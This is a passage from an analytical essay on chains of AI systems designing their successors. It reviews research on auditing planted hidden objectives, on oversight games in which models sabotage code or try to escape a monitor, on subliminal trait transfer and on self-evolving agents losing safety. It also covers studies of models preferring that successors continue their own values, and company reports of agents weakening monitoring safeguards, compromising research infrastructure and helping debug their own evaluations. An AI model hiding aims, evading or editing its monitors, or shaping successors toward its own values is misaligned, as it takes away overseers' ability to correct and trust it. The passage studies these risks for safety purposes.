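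*What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion of the workshop report, quotes the tie-breaking consideration, which was that work on emulation would probably bring superintelligence sooner, and having less time to prepare seemed bad. One participant asked whether this was also an argument against speeding up de novo AI, and was told that it was.

The two workshops don't necessarily contradict each other, because emulation could be the safest kind of AI even if attempts to build it usually produced something worse. According to the discussion, the 2011 group estimated that a future in which de novo AI came first had about a 14 percent chance of going well. Suppose a push for emulation has an 85 percent chance of producing brain-inspired AI first, and that brain-inspired AI goes well 5 percent of the time. Emulation would then have to go well 65 percent of the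 time for the push to match that 14 percent. If brain-inspired AI goes well 10 percent of the time, emulation needs to go well only 37 percent of the time. The 5 and 10 percent figures are invented, but they show that a small disagreement about how often brain-inspired AI goes well could reverse the recommendation.

The 2011 result is weak evidence about the future. The participants had come to a workshop run by an organization that worried about AI, so they weren't a fair sample of neuroscientists or engineers. The report notes "many shortcomings in the design of this expert elicitation". The participants also made their guesses years before anyone had trained a large language model. Their 85 percent figure compares emulation only with brain-inspired AI, but de novo AI has since advanced the most.

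More recent judgments are no more encouraging about dates. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 review by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, cites a workshop that ranked emulation the most impactful and least feasible of the approaches it considered. In a survey of 312 neuroscientists published in 2025 by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, the median respondent expected an emulated worm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125.

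That is more than 70 years later than Schons's optimistic date for a human. Neuroscientists may know little about how fast microscope prices will fall, and Schons has spent a year talking mostly to people who want emulation to succeed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so experts who are both well informed and neutral would be hard to find.

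### Whether the research does more harm than good

If emulation would be safe but arrive too late, an obvious response is to speed it up. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) reports on a meeting held in Oxford that May. In its invitation to the meeting, Foresight wrote that people had begun to expect human-level AI sooner and that some wondered whether emulation could catch up. It also recalled an older, unresolved worry that the necessary neuroscience would help people build powerful AI without making it safer.

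This worry can be extended into an argument that emulation research is harmful on balance. Before researchers can emulate a whole brain, they will learn how some neurons store information, then how some regions of the brain solve problems. AI companies will be able to use each discovery, such as a better learning rule, at once. A project that stops four-fifths of the way through might have given them many of the brain's abilities without any person's values. The benefit comes only when the emulation is complete, and projects this hard often aren't finished. Secrecy would help if it worked, but a project with thousands of staff would have to keep its secrets for decades.

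One reply is that a brain can be mapped without being understood. Researchers have had the worm's wiring for forty years without learning from it how to build a clever machine, so governments could fund mapping but not research on the learning rules. A participant in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress* similarly guessed that emulation offers more research topics that don't help brain-inspired AI much. Funding only the mapping is reasonable for the next few years, but an emulation eventually needs the learning rules, both to do useful work and to keep the researcher's values.

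Another participant doubted that brain-inspired AI would come first, because knowing how to simulate a neuron might help as little as knowing how to make a transistor. The reply was that evolution has already shaped neurons for intelligence, and the brain is a working example of how to put them together. Engineers could also copy one of the simpler parts without waiting for the rest.

A third reply, which has become more persuasive since 2011, is that a few hundred emulation researchers probably won't change the pace of AI development much. AI companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year and have come this far with very little detailed neuroscience. If this reply is right, emulation research is fairly harmless, but for the same reason it is unlikely to overtake de novo AI.

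### If de novo AI comes first

AI built from scratch already writes software and proves theorems, while nobody can fully emulate a worm. For an emulated researcher to start the chain of AIs designing their successors, governments would probably have to halt the development of more capable AI for decades.

Very capable AI could speed up emulation by correcting maps, designing experiments and searching for simpler models of neurons. But Schons doubts that this would shorten the whole process as much as people expect, because much of the work is limited by the speed of chemical and physical processes. Tissue has to soak, swell and take up stain, and neurons grown in dishes need months to mature. A careful team would also want to emulate a mouse before it destroyed a human brain. Even if the whole process took only a year, which would be very fast, a chain of AI generations growing by one a month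 would be twelve generations long when the first emulation started running.

Most of the argument still holds after this change. Premises 5 and 6 don't mention brains, and premise 4 is true from the start because none of the systems is a copy of anyone. Premise 3 becomes the claim that people will ask AI to design AI, which doesn't depend on the price of emulation. The argument does lose premise 2, its only reassuring step. The first designer's values would come from training, and somebody would have to verify those as well.

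This makes the outlook somewhat worse, but most of the danger was already in the later generations. If the first designer has only an 80 percent chance of having good values, the chance that the earlier example's unchecked chain of twenty generations turns out well falls from 36 to 29 percent.

An emulation that arrived late could still serve as the stored judge, but it would be barely faster than living people and far more expensive. The case for using it would be stronger during a long pause in AI development, when nobody was in a hurry and the price mattered less.

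The laboratory would also need to consider who had made the emulation it was using as a judge. If a de novo AI had worked out the missing learning rules and filled the gaps in the scan, the emulation would be one of that AI's successors, and an AI with bad values might make an emulation that tended to approve of the AI's plans. The surest test would be to compare the emulation with the researcher over several months, but any scanning method now available would have destroyed the researcher's brain.

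## Experiments on finding and passing on values in AI models

The experiments that bear on premises 4 to 6 use language models rather than emulations, so they are evidence only by analogy. They also study traits much simpler than a person's values. Researchers usually train a model to have one odd habit or preference, such as flattering its users or liking cats, and then test whether anyone can find it or whether it spreads to another model. Because the researchers planted the trait, they know the right answer, which no laboratory would know about a real successor.

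### Searching for a planted aim

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective. AI companies often train models using a reward model, a program that scores their answers. Marks's team taught their model about supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving extra credit to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit the flaws without admitting it. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model.

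Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found it. Those three could examine the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The fourth could only send the model messages. A designer who has just built a successor would have access to its training data and weights too, so this result counts against a strong version of premise 5. But the training data included documents describing the flaws, which a search could find. If a successor developed a bad aim that nobody intended, there might be no such documents.

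Human teams can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator and built 56 models to test it on. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret loyalty to one country's interests or a habit of inventing citations. The team planted each behavior in two ways, by training on examples of it or on documents describing it, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The investigator questioned a model, made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right.

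With ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of its attempts. The best additional tool, which used another AI to write many varied passages for the model to continue, raised this to 58 percent. The continuations often revealed the behavior. The tool worked more than 80 percent of the time on models that had learned their behavior from documents. On models that had learned from examples and had the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate across all tools was 22 percent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. A copied researcher would probably teach a successor largely by example, which was the harder case here.

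Tools for reading a model's internal activity gave limited help. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker secrecy training, they raised the success rate from about 40 to 47 percent. On models with the stronger secrecy training, the tools did slightly worse than chat alone. One tool, meant to make models more honest, reduced the overall success rate to 22 percent because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed the false leads.

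The investigator sometimes missed evidence it already had. One model had learned to cheat on programming tests, and a tool revealed internal activity related to the format of such tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. A better investigator might have followed this up, and much more capable models than Haiku 4.5 now exist, so 58 percent is probably not the highest score possible. But the scoring was also generous, because a program that knew the answer picked the right guess out of ten. With a real successor, somebody would have to test all ten guesses, and perhaps none would be right.

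The figures in *AuditBench* show how much the quality of the search matters, although the paper doesn't give a rate for the chain of designers. In the earlier chain model, a check that catches 58 percent of bad designs would reduce the failure rate per generation from 5 percent to about 2 percent, while one that catches 22 percent would reduce it only to about 4 percent.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a more successful search. The researchers planted three aims in each of two models, including advertising a fictional dessert and defending Ptolemy's astronomy. They then compared each model's internal activity with that of a panel of reference models and examined the parts that the panel's activity didn't explain. This led them to internal features that corresponded to the planted aims. When they suppressed these features strongly enough,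 the models stopped pursuing the aims altogether.

However, the researchers found the features by comparing text that showed the aim with text that didn't. The method is therefore promising for a laboratory that already suspects something, but less so for one that has no idea where to look. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also raises a worry that applies to both studies, that success at finding planted behaviors may not carry over to behaviors that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues think their models may be easier to audit than naturally misaligned ones, because narrow training tends to leave clear traces.

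### When the overseer is weaker

Haiku 4.5 was probably more capable than the models it investigated, but each designer in the chain has to check a system more capable than itself. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harder that is.

The experiments used four games in which one language model acts as an overseer and another tries to defeat it. In Mafia, villagers try to work out which player is secretly killing them. In Debate, a judge chooses between two AIs that argue for opposite answers to a question. In the third game, a reviewer looks for deliberate sabotage in a computer program. In the fourth, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping the company that made it, while another model narrates the events.

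Each model receives a rating in each role, on the Elo scale that chess players use. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has an even chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

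In three of the games, extra ability helped overseers more than it helped their opponents. The exception was the sabotage game, where abler saboteurs were more likely to write sabotage that worked but no better at hiding working sabotage from the reviewer. So cleverer systems don't always get harder to catch when their overseers improve too. The chain's difficulty comes from the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees.

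Engels and colleagues next calculated what happens if people close the gap in steps, as in Armstrong's chain, which fails if any overseer loses.

Suppose the final system is 500 points more able than the first overseer, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. Suppose the game favors the overseer by 200 points when both sides are equally able. With one step, the overseer is 500 − 200 = 300 points behind and has a 15 percent chance of succeeding. With two steps of 250 points, each overseer is 50 points behind and has a 43 percent chance, so the chance that both succeed is 0.43 × 0.43, or about 18 percent.

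| Steps | Increase in ability at each step | Overseer's position | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 300 behind | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 250 | 50 behind | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 167 | 33 ahead | 55% | 16% |
| 5 | 100 | 100 ahead | 64% | 11% |

Two steps are best here, though they help very little. If the game favored the overseer by 800 points, three steps would be best and would succeed about 93 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for a single step. If the game favored neither side, one step would be best and would succeed 5 percent of the time, because more steps would only add chances to lose. Small steps are therefore a good plan when checking is much easier than deceiving, but even then there is a limit to how small they should be. As the overseer's advantage grows very large, the best step size approaches about 174 points.

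From their measured ratings, Engels and colleagues estimated the best achievable success rate when the final system was 400 points more capable than the first overseer. The rate was 51.7 percent for Debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for the sabotage game and 9.4 percent for the escape game. The Debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. All four rates fell as the capability gap grew.

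These are poor odds, but they assume a system that is trying to defeat its overseer. If most designers produce successors with good intentions, the odds would be far too pessimistic as estimates of how often an entire chain fails. The models dated from early 2025 or before and were only playing a role the researchers had given them. The researchers measured single contests and calculated the results for several steps. The calculation treats every system that an overseer beats as a trustworthy overseer for the next contest, but someone would still have to fix or replace a bad system after it was caught.

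### Traits that pass through unrelated data

If inspection is unreliable, a designer might hope that its values would carry over to a successor without anyone specifying them. Something like this happens between language models. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can acquire another model's traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits, an effect they named subliminal learning.

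*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue lists of numbers. They train a "student" model on these numbers, which contain no mention of cats. The student may then answer "cat" when asked for its favorite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found that this mostly worked when teacher and student started from the same base model, and they had a mathematical explanation. A simplified version supposes that training changes the weights only slightly and tries to reduce the squared difference between the two models' outputs. Let d be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about Jd. Training the student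 to match them moves its weights in the direction JᵀJd. To find out whether this takes the student toward the teacher, we multiply it by d:

d · JᵀJd = |Jd|².

A square can't be negative, so the student moves toward the teacher or, at worst, sideways. This is true whatever the outputs are about, even if they are lists of numbers. But the guarantee holds only if both models start from the same weights, because for a student that started from different weights, the change d might have nothing to do with cats.

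*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared two student models trained on the same million number sequences, generated by a version of Qwen, a language model developed in China, that favored cats. After training, the student that was also a Qwen model named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers. The other student, Meta's Llama, named it in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

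Skills transfer in much the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student with a different base model from the teacher's scored 9.5 percent, practically the same as a comparison student whose teacher had no special skill, which scored 9.3 percent. Direct practice raised the first of these two students' scores to about 81 percent, so it was able to learn the skill. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found that three animal preferences didn't transfer between Qwen and another model, OLMo, in either direction.

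More recent experiments suggest that the rule about base models usually holds but has exceptions. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separately varied the starting weights, training data, size and architecture of small models. When teacher and student shared a base model, 97 percent of the Pythia students ended up with a stronger preference than any comparison student, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed, only 19 percent did, with a typical increase of 0.8 points. When the architectures differed, 14 percent did, with a typical increase of 2.5 points. These effects are too frequent to be chance, so a shared base model isn't strictly necessary. However, the strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after so much training that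 the students got worse at ordinary language.

The form of the training data also affects whether traits transfer. In another method Tang and colleagues tried, the student writes text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next word. This transferred a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and among the smallest models they tested, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites another experiment in which ordinary prose carried traits from one model family to another.

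For the copied researcher, this evidence mostly supports premise 4. An emulation and an AI built from scratch share no starting weights, so the researcher can't expect its values to pass to a successor just through work they share. Prose and detailed grading seem to carry traits further, and the researcher would surely use both in teaching. Some of its traits might therefore get through, perhaps including ones it would rather not pass on, such as impatience. But a fondness for bears is very different from caring about people, and no experiment has passed a whole set of values between unlike minds in this way.

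The same effect could be much stronger later in the chain if the fifth system makes the sixth by retraining a copy of itself, because the two would have the same starting weights. That could help preserve good values, but it would preserve a fault just as well. An inspector might miss the fault even after reading all the training data, which might contain only lists of numbers.

Tang and colleagues also found that a teacher's own preference does not fully predict what it will pass on. They made two sets of teachers with about equally strong preferences for bears. One set had learned from documents that stated the preference at the end, and the other from documents that stated it at the start. The first set passed on much more of the preference. A laboratory that had accurately measured an AI designer's values could therefore still be surprised by the values its successor acquired.

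Most of this work concerns animal preferences, and most of Tang and colleagues' detailed experiments used models with only 160 million parameters, far smaller than today's leading ones. Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on instead of all the weights, but Tang and colleagues found the effect without LoRA.

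### Agents that change themselves

An AI system can also change into a new version of itself without creating a separate successor. Many AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, keep notes on past work, write their own tools or retrain on problems they invented. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested how safely agents behaved before and after such changes.

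One coding agent spent three rounds on ordinary programming problems and wrote down strategies that had worked. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4 percent before the rounds to 54.4 percent with its notes available. When the researchers told it to treat the notes as references rather than rules, the rate rose to 66.9 percent.

Safety fell gradually over 200 steps in models that retrained on problems they had invented, but a customer-service agent changed more abruptly. It behaved consistently for about 50 rounds, then gave an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. By round 60 it was giving refunds freely. A laboratory that tested the agent at round 50 would have had no warning of this change.

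Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, saw a similar decline in all seven models they tested, although the agents kept notes only on harmless tasks. In one web-browsing test, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 17 to 23 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 37 to 50 percent for GPT-4o. Adding the same amount of other text hardly changed GPT-4o's result, so the content of the notes was responsible. The notes described how to finish tasks but not when to refuse them. In most tests safety fell early and then levelled off, but it kept falling in runs of more than 800 steps. Notes about past refusals improved safety but also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

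*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) also reports that well-behaved models moved quickly toward bad behavior when it earned them more reward. These results are good evidence that safe behavior can erode unintentionally, but weaker evidence that values change. The agents that kept notes never altered their underlying models, so deleting the notes would presumably have restored the old behavior. The copied researcher would be harder to restore because its memories would be part of its brain.

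Other experiments tried to keep a model's behavior within set limits. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) had a model revise its answers to 189 tasks up to 20 times, with automatic checks after each revision. Its scores rose by 18 percent on programming and 17 percent on mathematics, and it broke none of the researchers' rules on those tasks. On questions that test truthfulness, its score rose by only 4 percent and it broke the rules 170 times, mostly by making things up.

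Average drift stayed below the researchers' limit on all three kinds of task, but the procedure helped keep the average down by stopping any task that exceeded the limit. The drift measure compared the meaning, wording and format of answers, so it could miss a change in values that left the answers looking similar. The paper also gives two incompatible figures for the share of tasks that stabilized, 27.5 and 91.5 percent, which is another reason for caution.

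*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger success. The researchers had language models repeatedly rewrite small programs that must check for permission before acting. Each series of rewrites began with a correct program, and in the main experiments the models tried to make it more efficient. One obvious way to do this is to store the fact that a user has permission instead of checking every time. The researchers then introduced a new rule under which someone else could withdraw the permission without changing the program's own record, so relying on that record was no longer safe.

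The researchers ran 48 series with selection methods from existing self-improvement systems. In 22 of them, the system was still using an unsafe program after 100 rounds, although its archive also contained a correct one. It kept choosing the unsafe program because that program had scored high on the old tests. When the researchers rescored the archived programs under the new rule, the system chose a correct program in all 48 series. Six of those programs still failed on separate tests with unfamiliar combinations of events.

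Zhang and colleagues also looked at 14 cases in which the program in use was unsafe and both proposed replacements failed. Going back to the original program restored safety in all 14, while keeping the current program left an unsafe one in use each time. Asking a model to improve the original again tended to work better than asking it to repair the failed version. With full testing and a safe program to return to, the final programs were correct and still cut running costs by more than 43 percent, not counting the cost of the tests.

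This is direct evidence that repeated self-improvement need not reduce safety. It also supports keeping a trusted original outside the chain, as the laboratory could do with the researcher's scan. The approach worked so well partly because permission can be defined exactly. The original program also stayed correct under the new rule because it checked every request afresh. When another rule change made every stored program wrong, the system had to pause until it had a new one that passed. A stored researcher could become outdated in the same way, and no test would show it as clearly.

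### Choosing a successor's loyalties

In these experiments, people decided what would count as an improvement. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) asked what models would choose if they could decide whom a successor should serve. They first trained several versions of each of five open models on short dialogues about what the word "I" means. Depending on the version, the model learned that it was its weights, the conversation it was having, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes and no advice about how to act.

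Each version then read a scenario in which it had built a more capable successor and was about to retire. It could train the successor as its own continuation, make it obey the retiring model, or have it follow the human operator. The original models, without the extra training, chose the operator 96 percent of the time. The versions that identified with their weights or their conversation, neither of which a successor could carry on, chose the operator about 85 percent of the time. The versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose the operator between 41 and 46 percent of the time, and a continuation of themselves about as often.

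The 96 percent figure is reassuring because the original models are closest to what people use. But the models' choice depended on the question. In another scenario, which had no option to follow the operator, they chose a successor with their own preferences 98 percent of the time.

All of these are answers to multiple-choice questions. No model built a successor, so nobody knows whether the models would have acted as they answered. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once.

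The copied researcher would have a far firmer sense of self than these models, and many people regard their values as part of who they are. If the pattern held for an emulation, it would want its successor to carry on its values, as the laboratory hoped in the original story. But a later system with bad values might be just as keen to pass them on, and less willing to let people choose different ones.

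### An experiment nobody has run

No experiment has started from known values and followed them through a long chain of designers, each more capable than the last. Shao and colleagues followed agents for up to 100 rounds of interaction, but the language model behind each agent stayed the same. Cloud and colleagues knew exactly which trait the teacher had, but the student was usually no more capable than the teacher. AI companies monitor the agents that help with their research, but they don't know for certain what values those agents started with.

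*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested one link of such a chain for capability, not values. The researchers compared an agent produced by self-improvement with the human-designed agent that had driven the process, to see which was better at improving other agents. After three runs of 50 steps each, the human-designed agent was only slightly ahead, and the researchers called the result inconclusive.

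Two surveys identify the same gap. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls it an open question whether goals and constraints would survive longer sequences of updates, since existing evidence covers only a limited number of updates. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) says it "remains open" whether a system can stay safe from one cycle to the next without human involvement.

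The experiment would be hard to run with frontier models. Training ten generations of increasingly capable models would be very expensive, and somebody would have to judge the values of the last one, which is the problem the experiment is supposed to study. To avoid both difficulties, researchers could plant several values in a very weak model, let it and its successors design ten generations that were all still weaker than today's best systems, and have those systems and human experts examine each generation. That would give the first real measurement of how fast values drift in a chain of AI designers, at least while the judges are more capable than every model in the chain.

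## What AI companies report about AI building its successors

AI companies have begun using AI to build new AI, without starting from an emulated brain. Their language models now write most of the code for new models, run many of the experiments and help test the results. The companies call this recursive self-improvement, though people still direct the work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

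### How much of the work AI does

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". This is a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI gave more detailed figures in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents finished, without help, 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent at writing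 the code that serves finished models. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the increases may overstate how much the agents improved.

The agents are also much less reliable than their benchmark scores imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' data with popular forecasts. Its figures imply that, with an 80 percent success rate, OpenAI's agents can handle tasks of about 12 minutes and Google's can handle tasks of about nine minutes, while extrapolating from benchmarks gives almost 27 hours.

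Whether AI contributes ideas as well as labor matters to the argument about successors. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers said people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they were asked about. But they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

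Google DeepMind gave two accounts of its progress that seem to conflict. In October, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that the company had seen no significant speed-up and that its internal index of capability was rising at a steady rate. On November 29, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both accounts could be true. If improvements get harder to find each year, AI might help a great deal and still only keep progress steady. Google released four Gemini 4 models in just over five weeks, but frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster gains in ability. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process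 runs on its own.

The Chinese article *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (虎嗅网, 2026) gives Google's figures for September. AI made 91.3 percent of code changes, but only 11.9 percent of requests to merge new code were fully autonomous, meaning a person gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. The author infers that people had to steer, correct or rewrite the other 88.1 percent. That may overstate the need for people, because three instructions that only told the AI to continue would also put a request in that group.

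Anthropic reports some of the most striking figures, but outsiders are less able to check them. In *When AI builds itself*, the company reported that its model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company was merging as of May 2026. Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the most open-ended coding tasks, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier, although a Claude model judged whether it had succeeded. According to The Rundown AI, a newer Anthropic index estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad request while people supervise. Some of the ratings behind the index come from Claude.

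METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had no controlled experiment to test this, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Anthropic also tested Claude's judgment about what to try next. The company chose 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second Claude, given the session's outcome, preferred the suggestion of Claude Mythos Preview to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. When Anthropic repeated the test with moments when the researcher had chosen well, the second Claude preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent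 of the time.

Another of the company's projects bears directly on premise 5. In April 2026 a group of Claude agents studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They tried to close the gap between the weak supervisor's score and the score of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. This is the kind of research Eth hoped emulations would do, and it suggests that AI designers might get better at checking their successors as well as building them. But the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. In addition, the agents could measure their progress because people had given them a scoring rubric, and nobody has such a rubric for a successor's values.

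### The checks between one model and the next

A new model can start helping build its successor as soon as the company's researchers can use it, which is often before the public can. Anthropic's data on coding, for example, include a period when only its staff had access to Mythos Preview. Tests that a company completes just before public release may therefore protect customers but come after the model has already helped build its successor.

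In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI divides its safeguards into those for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Models in training have no internet connection. If monitors detect that one has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, and research systems can stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). When employees begin to use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and watches its behavior closely. OpenAI adds protections against misuse by the public in the last stage, external deployment.

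Companies differ in the details, but the checks come in roughly this order:

| Check | When | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation and automatic stops | During training | Software, with people able to intervene |
| Monitoring of reasoning and actions | During training and internal use | AI models of the same or an earlier generation, with people following up alerts |
| Alignment tests and audits | Before and during internal use, and again before release | AI models question the new model and score its behavior, and people examine it too |
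| Inspection of internal activity | Before some releases | Researchers using software tools |
| Decision to scale up, pause or release | Throughout | People |
| Review of real conversations | After release | AI models |

Companies describe many of these tests in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. In a typical Anthropic audit, one AI model plays the users in many invented situations, and another scores how the new model behaves. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the company's researchers also looked inside the model for activity linked to recognizing a test. When they suppressed this activity, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so its good behavior had depended partly on recognizing the test. Inspecting the model's internals exposed a weakness in the other tests, which the experiments with planted aims might not have led anyone to expect.

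In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, used the model to debug the software for the model's own evaluations. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its tests this way. Unlike the successor in the story of the copied researcher, which its designer tests, Claude Opus 4.6 helped repair its own tests.

OpenAI reported in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its behavior.) Earlier in the year it used GPT-5.4 to look for misalignment in its internal coding agents. To monitor its newest model, a company has to use either an older model or a copy of the newest. An older model has a longer record of good behavior,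 but it might lose to a more capable opponent, as overseers often did in the games that Engels and colleagues studied. A copy is as capable as the model it monitors but probably has the same faults.

Outside testers have found gaps in one company's monitoring of its internal agents, and agents can also damage monitoring themselves. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. An agent that can edit a company's research software may also be able to edit its monitoring software, so a company needs to keep the two separate.

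People can't check all of the AI's work themselves. OpenAI's agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays. A researcher who spent the whole workday checking this work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it. Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes to its code, and calculated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. This is valuable because good engineers had missed those bugs. But Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck, and the obvious remedy is to have Claude do more of the reviewing.

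### Whether people use their power to stop

OpenAI's leaders still decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service it used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The newsletter thezvi quotes a report that the chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models for the slowdown, and that a larger training run remained on hold. The newsletter also describes another occasion, when OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model for further testing even though its employees liked using it.

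Restricting work on one model doesn't necessarily slow the whole company. In August OpenAI found signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, and allowed work on it only in more secure environments. The computing allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 percent in a week, but the allocation for other models rose by 17.2 percent. That increase made up about 85 percent of the loss, which implies that the total fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI later concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that it needed stronger safeguards. The threshold depends on what a model can do, so a less capable model with worse values wouldn't have triggered it.

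Some company leaders now want stronger rules. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It would like these documents to become safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments used in other dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but doesn't think AI companies can make them as rigorous yet.

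On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that Congress require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained breakthrough model to develop the next one. This resembles Chalmers's cautious intelligence explosion, except that the caution would come from a law rather than from the AI's own reluctance. The delay is better timed than a test before public release because it comes just before one generation starts to build another. But it would only be as useful as the tests people could run in that time.

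### Comparing the companies with the copied researcher

The copied researcher starts with one person's values, while the companies' models learn from text written by a huge number of people and then from further training. Their training text contains far more about kindness than any researcher has read, but that doesn't show that the models care about it. The companies' chain therefore starts without premise 2.

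Premise 3 has turned out to be true, but for a different reason. An emulation's owners would want a new design because emulations are expensive, while the companies want AI to design AI mainly to save time, and they seem to want it very much. In an OpenAI survey, the median respondent said they would trade 40 percent of their team's staff for three months of access to frontier agents.

Unlike in the story, a company's successive models may be closely related. If engineers make a new version by training an old one further, a hidden trait might pass between them in the way Cloud and colleagues found.

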